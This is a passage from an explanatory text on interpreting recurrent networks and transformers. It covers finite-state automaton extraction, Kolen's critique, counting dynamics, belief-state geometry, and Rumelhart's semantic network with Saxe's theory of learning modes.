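| 2 | T → 2, V → 4 |
| 3 | X → 2, S → 5 |
| 4 | P → 3, V → 5 |

TSXS is legal, for example, because it passes through states 1, 1, 3 and 5. Each of the five letters appears twice in the table, with different successors each time. An opening T leads to S or X, but a T in state 2 leads to T or V, so the current letter alone is not enough to predict which letters can come next.

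Cleeremans and his colleagues trained one of Elman's simple recurrent networks, with only three hidden units, to predict the next letter in 60,000 strings. They counted a letter as predicted if its output unit's activation was above 0.3. The network then accepted every legal string in a set of 70,000 random ones and rejected all the others. This was an easy test, since two-thirds of random strings break the grammar at the first letter. The network's performance on legal strings of over 100 letters was more impressive, because it predicted every possible next letter at each step and no others.

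Clustering the hidden vectors produced groups that matched the states of the grammar, whatever the current letter was. Within each group, the vectors were divided by the route the string had taken, which a finite-state machine does not record. Networks with more hidden units than they needed passed the same tests, but their clusters did not clearly correspond to the grammar's states. Correct behaviour therefore does not show that a network has the same states as the machine that generated its training data.

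Information about the route through the grammar can be useful. In another experiment, strings could have at most eight letters. After TSSXXV, the next letter can be P or V, but after TSSSXXV only V leaves room to finish. In a network with 15 hidden units, the activities for P and V were 0.54 and 0.48 after the first string and 0.02 and 0.97 after the second.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues also clustered the hidden vectors before training, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg and Elman had not reported doing. The untrained network already grouped its vectors by letter and, within each letter, by the preceding letters, though the distances were small. After 100 passes through a smaller set of strings, the network grouped letters with similar successors and had lost almost all information about the route. By pass 700 it clearly separated the two uses of the same letter. This separation is good evidence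 of learning, unlike clusters by letter or recent history, which were present before training.

The network also tended to lose information unless it was needed at every step. In a harder grammar, the last letter depended on the first, with an unrelated string between them. After 2.4 million letters of training, a network with 15 hidden units still could not predict which final letter was correct. When Cleeremans and his colleagues made the middle letters depend slightly on the first, the network predicted the last letter correctly in 66.9% of strings, but its accuracy fell to chance with seven letters in between.

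### From a hidden layer to a table of states

C. Lee Giles and his colleagues wanted to obtain the whole machine from the network, including the transitions between states. They used second-order networks, where each weight multiplies the activity of a hidden unit by that of an input unit:

hᵢ(t + 1) = f(Σⱼₖ Wᵢⱼₖ hⱼ(t) aₖ(t))

Here h and a are the hidden and input activities and f is the logistic function. Only one input unit is on at a time, so each symbol has its own weights and therefore its own function from one hidden vector to the next. The network reads a string of 0s and 1s and has to accept or reject it at the end, with one hidden unit giving the answer.

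Giles, Miller and colleagues (1991), in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted the machine in four steps:

1. Divide each hidden unit's range into q equal intervals. With N hidden units, this cuts the activation space into qᴺ boxes.
2. Start from the network's initial vector, feed in each symbol and note which box the new vector falls in. Each new box becomes a state, and the first vector to reach it represents the whole box.
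3. Repeat from each new state until no symbol leads to a new box. Mark a state as accepting if the answer unit is above 0.5 there.
4. Merge the states that no continuation of the string can distinguish.

The number of boxes grows very fast, but a trained network usually visits only a few of them. An invented example shows how the last step works. Suppose a network has learned to reject any string with three 0s in a row, and the first three steps give six states, starting from A:

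| State | After 0 | After 1 | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | Yes |
| B | D | A | Yes |
| C | B | A | Yes |
| D | E | C | Yes |
| E | F | E | No |
| F | E | F | No |

The computer first divides the states into two groups, the accepting states A, B, C and D and the rejecting states E and F. A 0 takes D to a rejecting state but takes A, B and C to accepting ones, so D needs its own group. B then needs its own group too, because a 0 takes it to D. No symbol separates A from C or E from F, so the smallest machine has four states, which stand for zero, one, two, and at least three 0s in a row.

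Giles and his colleagues tested the procedure on a randomly generated ten-state machine that they had not looked at. They trained four networks on its first 1,000 strings, and three learned them all. Different values of q gave different machines, many with over 100 states, but the same ten-state machine came from both a network with 6 hidden units and one with 10. They guessed that this was the original machine and then confirmed it. The networks themselves made mistakes on up to about 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols.

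Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with 25 networks for each of several training sets, using strings from another random ten-state machine. From each network they extracted machines with q from 2 to 10. The heuristic they recommend is to take the machine with the lowest q that gets every training string right, which was also the smallest such machine in all their experiments. The average errors were:

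| Training strings | Test strings | Network | Extracted machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | All up to 15 symbols | 0.84% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | Random, 1,000 symbols | 4.59% | 0.02% |
| 300 | All up to 15 symbols | 9.74% | 3.21% |
| 300 | Random, 1,000 symbols | 25.89% | 12.39% |
| 100 | All up to 15 symbols | 38.09% | 38.19% |
| 100 | Random, 1,000 symbols | 47.47% | 37.38% |

With enough training strings, the extracted machine is much more accurate than the network. Small deviations in the network's hidden vector can build up over a long string, but the machine returns to a fixed state after every symbol. This helps someone who wants to know the grammar, but it also means the machine describes the network less well than its accuracy suggests. On the longest strings, a machine with almost no errors must disagree with its network on nearly 5% of the answers.

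Raymond Watrous and Gary Kuhn placed the boundaries differently in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks* (1991). Their method records each hidden unit's activities over many strings and puts a boundary midway between neighbouring peaks in their distribution. It then builds a table of transitions. If the same state and symbol lead to two different states, it moves or removes boundaries to merge those two states. If one state has to both accept and reject, it splits the state. The process repeats until there are no contradictions. If no set of boundaries achieves this, the network may not have a finite-state interpretation. A single extraction by the method of Giles and his colleagues would not reveal this, because it follows only one vector per box and so cannot produce a contradiction.

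Watrous and Kuhn used seven simple languages that Masaru Tomita had introduced in 1982 and that became the standard test. Few of their networks correctly classified all strings of up to 10 symbols, but they extracted a correct machine from every one that did. They used a simplified version of the method, which treats two hidden vectors as the same state if they differ by less than a threshold in every unit. They set the threshold separately for each network, at values from 0.1 down to 0.00001. One network had learned to accept only strings of 1s and made no errors up to length 15. On a string of 100 1s, however, its hidden units began to oscillate after about the thirtieth symbol, and it gave the wrong answer. The machine extracted from this network was correct and did not show the oscillation.

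### Fool's gold

In *Fool's Gold* (1993), John Kolen argued that machines extracted in this way could be illusions. Two states of a finite-state machine are the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Kolen pointed out that the extraction methods group hidden vectors by how close they are now, which does not guarantee that they will give the same outputs later.

One of his examples is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. An observer writes A for a number in the lowest third, B for the middle third and C for the highest. Starting from 0.100, the rule gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and so on, while starting from 0.101 it gives 0.202, 0.404, 0.808, 0.616, 0.232 and so on. Counting the starting numbers, both letter sequences begin AABCBABC, but the ninth letter is B for the first and C for the second, because the gap between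 the numbers doubles at every step. An analyst who treats each third as a state finds that A is sometimes followed by A and sometimes by B, as if the system behaved at random. Smaller regions only delay the problem, since any two different numbers in the same region eventually separate.

Kolen showed the same effect in a recurrent network with three hidden units and no input. It outputs A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01, so close together that any reasonable clustering method would group them into one state. After one step the ball had stretched in one direction. By step seven some points produced A and others B, and after fifty steps they had spread over the whole region the network can reach. This sensitivity to initial conditions is one of the defining properties of chaos.

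His other objection concerns the analyst's choice of regions. A white dot on a spinning wheel has a very simple motion. An observer checks the dot at regular intervals and writes r if it is to the right of a line through the centre and l if it is to the left. If the dot turns 50 degrees between checks, it spends three or four checks on each side, so the record consists of units such as rrrllll and rrrrlll. At other speeds the runs are longer or shorter, but the numbers of r's and l's in a unit never differ by more than one. Kolen collected the units from wheels turning at all speeds into one language. A finite-state machine can't recognise this language, because it would have to remember an unlimited number of r's. The language is context-free, which is the next level of complexity in Noam Chomsky's hierarchy of formal languages.

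If the observer divides the wheel into three regions and writes r, c or l, the runs of all three letters have nearly equal lengths. The wheel has not changed, but the resulting language is now context-sensitive, one level higher again. Kolen concluded that it is "the researcher's bias" that makes a dynamical system equivalent to a finite-state machine.

The wheel example applies less directly to a trained network than the cloud of points does. A single wheel produces at most three different units with two regions and seven with three. The higher complexity comes from collecting the units of many wheels, whereas an analyst of a network studies one system at a time. *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Jacobsson, 2006) also reports Peter Tiňo's remark that Kolen makes both continuous time and continuous space discrete, while a recurrent network already moves in discrete steps.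 Jacobsson still accepts the main point, that dividing the same space differently can give a different kind of machine.

Kolen objected to treating the extracted machine as an explanation of the network. He conceded that this doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants the machine, and who can train a network, extract a machine, test it and throw the network away. Training is then a way to search for finite-state machines through continuous systems that can each be read as many different machines. Kolen doubted that it was the best way, since Dana Angluin had published an efficient algorithm for learning such machines in 1987.

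### Making the states discrete

Sreerupa Das and Michael Mozer changed the network so that it would have discrete states. In Das and Mozer's *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* (1993), they assume that the network should always be in one of a few true states c₁, c₂ and so on, and that the actual hidden vector h is a noisy version of one of them. After every symbol, the computer replaces h with an average of the true states, weighted by how probable each one is given h:

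ĥ = Σᵢ cᵢ P(i | h)

The assumed noise falls as the network's error falls. Suppose there are two equally common states, at 0 and 1, and the hidden value is 0.6. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the correction leaves the value at about 0.6. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the correction moves the value above 0.999, almost exactly to the nearest state. Training adjusts the positions of the states along with the weights, and a penalty removes states that the network doesn't need. On the seven Tomita languages, Das and Mozer's networks made fewer errors on 3,000 new strings than networks without clustering or networks clustered only after training.

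This makes a finite-state description accurate by design. It leaves open Kolen's question about ordinary networks, where the important issue is whether small differences between hidden vectors grow or shrink. A single unit that feeds back to itself can illustrate both cases. Suppose its activity y changes by y → f(w(y − ½)), where f is the logistic function. With w = 10, any value above 0.5 moves to 0.993 and any value below it to 0.007, and a small disturbance near either point shrinks about fourteenfold at each step. The unit stores one bit for as long as it runs. With w = 3, a value of 0.9 becomes 0.77, 0.69 and 0.64, and keeps falling towards 0.5. Over a few steps this unit also seems to store its starting value, but that information fades on longer strings.

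A point that attracts all nearby points, such as 0.993 here, is an attractive fixed point. Tiňo, Bill Horne, Giles and Pete Collingwood studied networks that exactly reproduce a finite-state machine, treating each input symbol as a separate dynamical system. They worked out when a loop in the machine, where a symbol leads from a state back to itself, corresponds to an attractive fixed point of that symbol's system. Similarly, a cycle through several states can correspond to a set of points that the network visits in turn. On this view, a network often learns a new state when a weight change creates a new fixed point. Mike Casey proved in 1996 that if a network performs a finite-state computation reliably despite noise, its state space must be divided into regions that correspond to the machine's states, so an analyst can in principle extract the machine.

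In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), Christian Omlin and Giles traced errors on long strings to unstable internal states, and proved that one can set the weights of a second-order network so that its states remain stable for strings of any length. These results show that Kolen's cloud of points cannot occur within the states of a network that computes a finite-state language reliably. They do not help an analyst decide whether a particular trained network is reliable in this way, and many networks from the 1990s were not, since their errors increased on long strings.

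In 1997, Alan Blair and Jordan Pollack suggested testing whether a network implements a finite-state machine by extracting machines with finer and finer boxes. If the number of states keeps growing, it probably does not. Jacobsson's algorithm likewise starts with a coarse division and refines it where the extracted machine fails to predict the network. If the network is chaotic, the result is an approximate machine with probabilities on its transitions. He aimed for fidelity, or agreement with the network, and compared methods that aim for accuracy to a medical instrument that describes the patient as if completely healthy. His review, first published in 2005, found little progress since the early 1990s. The earliest method, from Giles's group, was still the most widely used, and hardly anyone had compared the alternatives.

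### Dynamical recognisers

Pollack, who developed the wheel argument with Kolen, proposed a way to describe recurrent networks without dividing up their activation space. His 1991 article *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers* defines a dynamical recogniser as a continuous space of states with a starting state, a set of symbols, a function for each symbol that maps each state to the next, and a decision function that accepts or rejects the final state. A finite-state machine is the special case where the recogniser visits only finitely many states.

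A recogniser can visit infinitely many points even if its functions are very simple. Suppose the state is a number x between 0 and 1, and the two symbols act as follows:

0: x → x/3  and  1: x → x/3 + 2/3

After a 0, x lies in the lowest third of the interval, and after a 1 it lies in the highest third. Strings that end in 10 put x between 2/9 and 1/3. Each earlier symbol narrows x to a smaller part of the interval, so x encodes the whole string, and recent symbols affect it most. The points that x can approach form the Cantor set, a fractal made of smaller copies of itself. Pollack found patterns of this kind when he plotted the states of some of his trained networks.

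Pollack also observed how a network learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. At first, long runs of 1s took the network's state towards a single point. Partway through training, the state suddenly began alternating between two points, one for odd and one for even. The network then handled strings much longer than those it had learned from. He was less successful with the Tomita languages. Watrous and Kuhn quoted his report that his networks learned none of them exactly, and attributed their own better results mainly to a training method that traces errors back through all the earlier steps.

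A network with a fractal set of states may still compute something simple. If the recogniser above accepts strings whose final x is greater than ½, it accepts exactly those that end in 1, which a two-state machine can do. Tiňo and colleagues later showed that untrained recurrent networks with small weights also arrange their states by recent symbols, often in fractal patterns, because each symbol shrinks the state space towards a different point. The clusters that Servan-Schreiber and his colleagues found before training are an early example.

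### Counting by halving and doubling

The clearest case for continuous dynamics is a language that no finite-state machine can recognise. It consists of strings of n a's followed by exactly n b's, such as aaabbb. In *Learning to count without a counter*, Janet Wiles and Elman (1995) trained small recurrent networks to predict the next symbol in a series of such strings. The first b is unpredictable, but a network that has counted the a's can then predict the remaining b's and the start of the next string. Some networks with only two hidden units learned to do this, and also handled strings somewhat longer than those in training.

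Wiles and Elman found no unit that goes up by a fixed amount with each a. Paul Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999) analysed the mechanism more fully in *A Recurrent Neural Network that Learns to Count*. While the network reads a's, its state moves towards an attractive fixed point in ever smaller steps, and the remaining distance encodes how many a's have arrived. The first b moves the state near a different fixed point, which repels it in one direction. Each further b moves the state farther from this point, and when the distance is large enough, the network predicts the end of the string. For the counts to match, the expansion on b must undo the contraction on a, so the two rates must multiply to about 1 near the fixed points.

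The idea can be reduced to one number x, which starts at 1. Each a halves it and each b doubles it, and the system predicts the end of the string when x rises above 0.75 after a b. For aaabbb, x takes the values

1 → 0.5 → 0.25 → 0.125 → 0.25 → 0.5 → 1

After n a's and k b's, x is 2ᵏ⁻ⁿ, so it returns to 1 exactly when k = n. In principle, n has no limit, and the system does not need a separate state for each count.

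In practice, precision limits how long a string the system can handle. Suppose that x is wrong by up to 0.001 after the last a. Each b doubles the error, and the system can fail if the error after n b's exceeds 0.25, the distance from 1 to the threshold. For n = 7 the error is at most 0.128, but for n = 8 it can reach 0.256. If x is accurate to one millionth, the system is safe up to n = 17, so a thousand times more precision adds only ten to the largest safe n.

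The two rates must also match closely. If each b multiplies x by 2.1 instead of 2, then for n = 9 the value before the last b is 0.74, just below the threshold. For n = 10 it is 0.78, above the threshold, so the system predicts the end one b too early. Training on short strings does little to make the rates match more exactly, which helps explain why the trained networks generalised only a little beyond their training strings.

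Dividing the range of x into ten equal boxes shows how extraction would misdescribe this system. The values 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 fall in different boxes, but every smaller value falls in the lowest one, so the extracted machine can count to three and treats all higher counts alike. With 1,000 boxes it can count to nine. The number of states keeps growing as the boxes shrink, which is the sign Blair and Pollack proposed. The finite-state description is accurate for short strings but does not explain why the system succeeds on longer ones. Describing the system as a counter explains that success but not its eventual failure, while a description in terms of contraction, expansion and precision explains both.

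### Extraction by questions

Interest in extraction returned with deep learning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), including Giles, went back to second-order networks in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. They gave credit scoring and medical diagnosis as examples of fields where people need to check a model before using it.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav, 2018) uses Angluin's algorithm, which Kolen had mentioned as an alternative to neural networks, with a trained network as the teacher. The algorithm runs chosen strings through the network, records which ones it accepts, and builds the smallest machine consistent with the results. This machine must then be compared with the network on all strings, which nobody can do directly.

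Weiss and her colleagues compare the state machine their algorithm proposes with a second one, made by dividing the network's state space into a few regions. When the two machines disagree about a string, the algorithm runs the string through the network. If the first machine was wrong, the string is a counterexample, and the algorithm uses it to build a better machine. If the division was wrong, the algorithm splits one of the regions. Unlike the early methods, this one can start with a very coarse division and refine it only where there is evidence of a mistake.

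The counterexamples also exposed errors in the networks. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and classified every string in its training and test sets correctly, but the procedure quickly found short strings that the network wrongly accepted. The test had missed these errors because its strings resembled the training data. The method still produces only finite-state machines, so it can only approximate a network that counts. Even when an extracted machine agrees with the network on every string the algorithm tries, the two may still disagree on others.

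### Belief states in transformers

Adam Shai and colleagues (2024) extended the question to transformers, the type of network behind large language models, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. A transformer processes all the earlier symbols together instead of copying a hidden layer from one step to the next. Its residual stream is the activation vector that each layer reads and adds to.

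Shai and his colleagues generated training data with hidden Markov models, which are finite-state machines with random transitions whose states an observer cannot see. Even an observer who knows all the rules can only have beliefs about the current state. Suppose someone repeatedly throws one of two coins, the first landing heads 80% of the time and the second 20%, with a 10% chance of switching coins before each new throw. An observer who starts undecided and sees heads believes with probability 0.8 that it was the first coin. Allowing for a switch, the probability that the next throw uses the first coin is 0.74. After that throw, again allowing for a switch, heads raises the probability to 0.84 and tails lowers it to 0.43. Each symbol thus has its own function for updating the belief, as in Pollack's dynamical recognisers.

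With three hidden states, an observer's belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. In one process that Shai and his colleagues chose, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal. They trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol and used linear regression to find the flat projection of its residual stream that best matched the beliefs. The projected points reproduced the fractal, and the match developed during training. In another process, some different beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but to different predictions later. The network's vectors matched the beliefs more closely than they matched the next-symbol predictions.

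This is better evidence of learning than a fractal alone, because the researchers calculated in advance which fractal to expect. But the regression, like a linear probe, shows only that information about the beliefs is present, not that the network's predictions depend on that projection. The method also requires knowing the hidden process, which researchers do for artificial data but not for ordinary text.

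Later work has looked at how transformers compute these geometries. Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied single-layer transformers, which can't update their beliefs one symbol at a time because they have to combine contributions from all the earlier symbols in parallel. When the researchers added this restriction to the equations for ideal belief updating, the equations predicted both the distorted shapes they found in the network and its pattern of attention to earlier symbols. Paul Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that recurrent networks and transformers can also learn compact representations of processes that no finite classical hidden Markov model generates. Beliefs about a finite set of ordinary states would not completely describe these networks.

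Another difficulty is that text depends on many things at once. If a process has ten independent parts with three states each, a single belief about the whole process takes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 probabilities, but separate beliefs about the parts take only 30. *Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (2026), by Shai and colleagues, reports that transformers trained on such processes tend to represent the parts separately, in perpendicular directions. Early in training they do this even when the parts are not quite independent and separating them makes predictions worse. These experiments also use artificial data, so it remains open whether large language models represent ordinary text in the same way.

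## Rumelhart's semantic network: how categories separate during training

Most of the analyses so far describe trained networks, but a hidden layer also changes in an orderly way during training. The best-known example is a small network trained on facts about living things, which Rumelhart published in 1990 and again, with Peter Todd, in 1993. He wanted a connectionist alternative to Ross Quillian's theory of memory from the 1960s. Quillian arranged concepts in a tree, in which a canary is a bird and a bird is an animal, and attached each fact to the most general concept it applies to. "Can fly" belongs with "bird" and "can move" with "animal", so a program has to climb two steps from "canary" to find that a canary can move. The theory wrongly predicts that people generally take longer to confirm general facts than specific ones.

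Rumelhart's network learns the facts in Quillian's tree without using a tree. In *Semantic Cognition*, Rogers and McClelland (2003) trained a copy of the network and recorded its hidden activity at several points to find out how the tree's categories emerge.

### Eight living things

The design simplifies Hinton's family-tree network. One group of input units stands for eight items: pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon. Another stands for four relations: "is a", "is", "can" and "has". The representation layer, which has eight hidden units, receives input only from the item units. This layer and the relation units feed a second hidden layer, which feeds 36 output units, one for each attribute. When the inputs for "canary" and "can" are on, the network should turn on "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing" and leave the other 32 outputs off.

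As in the family-tree network, the input code does not indicate which items are alike, so any grouping in the representation layer must come from learning the attributes.

Rumelhart also tested the network on a new item, a sparrow, using only the fact that it is a bird. He froze all the weights, started the representation units from a neutral pattern, and used backpropagation to adjust their activities to turn on the output for "bird". With the resulting pattern, the network strongly activated the attributes that the robin and canary share, including wings, feathers and flying. It partly activated "red" and "sing", each true of only one of the two.

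The sparrow test is more direct than Elman's plots of sentence paths because the experimenter sets the hidden vector and observes the outputs. In this test, a vector chosen only to produce the answer "bird" also produces the other attributes of birds.

### Plants and animals first

Rogers and McClelland trained the network on all 32 pairs of item and relation, in a new random order on each sweep. After about 3,500 sweeps, every output was within 0.1 of its target. They stopped at intervals, recorded the eight representation units for each item, and clustered the vectors:

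| Sweeps | Vectors in the representation layer |
|---|---|
| 50 | All eight are similar, with activities near 0.5 and only weak, random groups |
| 100 | Plants and animals are separate, but the oak is closer to the rose than to the pine |
| 150 | Trees, flowers, birds and fish are separate, and each item has its own pattern |

Rogers and McClelland also plotted the vectors' paths over the first 1,500 sweeps using multidimensional scaling, which places points on a page so that the distances between them match the original distances as closely as possible. The eight paths start bunched together, then split into two groups, then into smaller groups, and finally into single items. They call this progressive differentiation. McClelland and two colleagues had reported it for the same network in 1995.

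The output units include category names such as "plant", "animal" and "bird", so the network might just be copying categories that the designer supplied. Rogers and McClelland argue that these names are not essential, since the items would still share other attributes in the same pattern. They later trained a larger version of the network without any category names.

### Coherent covariation

Two properties covary if items that have one tend to have the other. Rogers and McClelland call this "coherent covariation" when it holds across a whole set of properties, such as having wings, having feathers and being able to fly. They explain the order of learning by how backpropagation treats such sets.

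At the start of training, all eight items produce nearly the same pattern in the representation layer. A change to the weights leaving that layer therefore has nearly the same effect on the outputs for every item. All four animals can move, so their corrections for "move" add up. Only the robin and canary can fly, so a correction that raises "fly" for the canary also raises it for the salmon, and the correction for the salmon reverses it. As long as the animals share a pattern, the network can learn what they have in common but not how they differ.

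Corrections to the weights into the representation layer pass back through the outgoing weights, so an attribute has little influence on an item's representation until the outgoing weights for that attribute have some useful structure. Rogers and McClelland measured the signals passed back for the canary and found that, when plants and animals were beginning to separate, attributes like "move" produced a much stronger signal than attributes like "fly" or "sing". Once the network had learned "move", the error for "move" died away. By then the representations of birds and fish had begun to differ slightly, and corrections for "fly" could start to accumulate.

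Frequency cannot explain the order. Three items are yellow (the daisy, canary and sunfish), and only two have wings, yet the network learned that the canary has wings long before it learned that it is yellow. The covariance of two properties shows the difference. It is the fraction of items with both properties, minus the product of the fractions with each:

wings and feathers: 2/8 − (2/8 × 2/8) = 0.19

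wings and yellow: 1/8 − (2/8 × 3/8) = 0.03

Being yellow is correlated with almost no other property, so the network learned it at about the same time as "can sing", which is true only of the canary. The network learns the properties that all eight items share, such as "can grow", most quickly, but they do almost nothing to separate the items because they push every representation in the same direction.

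Rogers and McClelland then computed the eigenvectors of the table of covariances, which is the calculation behind PCA. The first eigenvector separated plants from animals, the second birds from fish, and the third trees from flowers. The fourth separated red items from yellow ones, grouping the rose with the robin and the salmon, which are on a different branch of Quillian's tree. The order of the eigenvectors closely matched the order in which the network divided its items.

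On this account, breadth alone does not make a network separate a category early. Toys and tools are both broad categories, but their members have few properties consistently in common, so a network should be slow to separate them.

### Infants and patients

The network interested psychologists because children's concepts seem to develop in a similar order, as Frank Keil had found. Jean Mandler and her colleagues reported that infants of about seven months treat objects as alike if they share an abstract property, such as moving by themselves, even when the objects look different. Finer distinctions come later. Rogers and McClelland suggest that infants may be sensitive to coherent covariation, and that a property becomes important to them because it occurs with many others.

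Rogers and McClelland used the same network to model semantic dementia, a disease in which part of the temporal lobe wastes away and people gradually lose their knowledge of words and objects. One patient, J. L., named drawings of birds in four sessions over eighteen months. He called the eagle a duck, then twice a bird, and finally a horse. He called the rooster a chicken in the first two sessions, a bird in the third and a dog in the last. Specific names disappeared before general ones. They treat this as progressive differentiation in reverse, in which patients lose the finest distinctions between concepts first and the broadest last.

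To simulate the disease, Rogers and McClelland added random numbers to the weights from the item units to the representation layer, 50 times at each level of damage. The average activities of three outputs for the canary were:

| Level of noise | Can sing | Has wings | Can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 3.0 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.58 |

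They explain the result by the sizes of regions in activation space. The network answers "animal" over a large region and "canary" over a small one, so a slight shift can move the canary's vector out of the small region but leave it inside the large one. The table supports a clear difference between general properties and the rest. The difference between "sing" and "wings" is large under mild damage but nearly disappears at higher levels of damage.

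The damage experiment is also evidence that the clusters affect the network's answers. Sejnowski and Rosenberg showed that NETtalk's vectors formed a tree, but not that its branches affected the answers. Here the researchers added noise to the vectors, and the wrong names the network gave usually came from the correct side of the tree's division between plants and animals. The noise moved the vectors in random directions, so the experiment does not show which direction carries which distinction.

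### Modes and their learning curves

Rogers and McClelland explained the order of learning in words and supported their explanation with simulations. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived that order for a simpler kind of network whose equations can be solved exactly.

A deep linear network has a hidden layer but no logistic function. If x is the input vector, the hidden vector is W¹x and the output is W²W¹x, where W¹ and W² are the tables of weights into and out of the hidden layer. The hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can compute, because a single table of weights, W = W²W¹, would give the same output. But it changes how the network learns, because the effect of changing either table depends on the other.

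The theory starts from the table that records which items have which properties. An example close to theirs has four items and seven properties:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Can move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Can fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

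Singular value decomposition writes any such table as a sum of simpler tables, called modes:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

In each mode, v is a pattern over the items, u is a pattern over the properties, and the singular value s is the strength of the link between them. Both patterns have length 1, and the patterns of different modes are at right angles. The example has four modes:

| Distinction | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Singular value |
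|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all items alike) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | √7 = 2.65 |
| Animals or plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | √3 = 1.73 |
| Canary or salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oak or rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

The singular value for the animal–plant pattern can be checked by hand. Multiplying each row of the table by the pattern and summing gives 0 for "grow", 1 for "move", −1 for "roots", 0.5 for "fly" and "swim", and −0.5 for "bark" and "petals". The squares of these numbers add up to 3, so the singular value is √3. It is larger than the singular value for the difference between canary and salmon because the animal–plant distinction affects six of the seven properties, while the canary–salmon difference affects only two.

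Saxe and colleagues assume that the weights start out small and random, that each training step is small, and that the inputs for different items are unrelated. Each mode is then learned independently of the others. Let a be the strength that a mode has reached so far. Half of the mode is in the incoming weights and half in the outgoing ones, each of size √a, and each half grows at a rate proportional to the other. As a result,

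da/dt = (2/τ) · a(s − a)

where τ sets the time scale. The solution is an S-shaped curve that rises from the starting value a₀ to s:

a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

While a mode's strength a is tiny, it grows very slowly in absolute terms, then rises quickly and levels off. It reaches half its final value after a time of about (τ/2s)·ln(s/a₀), where s is the mode's singular value, a₀ is its initial strength and τ is the time constant of learning. Doubling the singular value therefore roughly halves this time.

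Suppose that τ is 1 and every mode starts at one millionth. The modes in the example get halfway at times 2.8, 4.1 and 6.9, with the last figure applying to both of the modes whose singular value is 1. (The calculation uses the plain table, where Saxe and colleagues average over examples, but this only changes the unit of time.) The percentages show how much of each mode the network has learned:

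| Time | All alike | Animals or plants | Canary or salmon, oak or rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 2% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 55% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

In a network without a hidden layer, by contrast, each mode that starts from zero follows b(t) = s(1 − e^(−t/τ)), so the fraction learned does not depend on s. All the modes are 63% complete at t = τ and 95% complete at t = 3τ. The network therefore learns the difference between a canary and a salmon as fast as the difference between an animal and a plant, and its learning curve has no steps.

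The steps also produce temporary mistakes. Once the network has learned only the first mode, its answer for every item is the average of all four, so the canary's "can swim" output is 0.25. After the network learns the animal–plant mode, this output rises to 0.5, the average for the two animals. It falls to 0 only when the network learns to separate canary from salmon. In the network without a hidden layer, the output stays at 0 throughout. Saxe and colleagues connect such errors to evidence that children can firmly hold false beliefs during periods when their concepts hardly change.

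The finished network shows no trace of this stage. Its answers are exactly right, and its hidden-layer vectors for the canary and the salmon are well apart, whereas at time 5 they almost coincide.

The theory can also be applied to the full table of eight items and 36 attributes in Rumelhart's network, ignoring the four relations. The largest singular value, 6.8, corresponds to what all the items share. The distinction between plants and animals has a value of 4.5, those between birds and fish and between trees and flowers about 3.0 each, and that between red and yellow 2.0. The remaining three values are between 1.0 and 1.4. This order matches the one Rogers and McClelland found in their eigenvectors. The theory predicts that birds and fish separate about one and a half times as far into training as plants and animals do, but Rogers and McClelland's published trees, at 50, 100 and 150 sweeps,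 are too far apart to test that ratio.

### Objections to the data and the theory

Rogers and McClelland expected readers to object that their training data were incomplete and partly inaccurate. For example, skin is hardly the most noticeable thing about animals, and an infant cannot observe that a tree is living. They replied that the names of the attributes do not matter, because only the pattern of shared attributes affects learning. The network would learn in exactly the same way if "has skin" became "has eyes", if "has roots" became "has underground parts", or if arbitrary codes replaced all the labels.

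The reply answers the complaint about particular attributes. But if the labels could be anything, a network that learned about eight vehicles whose properties overlapped in the same pattern would have the same hidden layer. This raises Fodor and Lepore's question about what gives a position in activation space its meaning, and the answer has to come from the items and properties that the researcher connected to the units.

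A more serious doubt is whether real experience is as tidy as the table. Rogers and McClelland enlarged their data to 21 items, including five land animals and awkward cases like the penguin, and also replaced the input units that each stood for one item with inputs describing the item's visible properties. They still chose all the attributes by hand. Simple recurrent networks can learn from less tidy material. When trained on about five million words of speech to children aged up to three, they develop grammatical and semantic features that help them predict the next word. These features do not depend on a hand-made table, but finding them at the end of training reveals little about the order in which they appeared.

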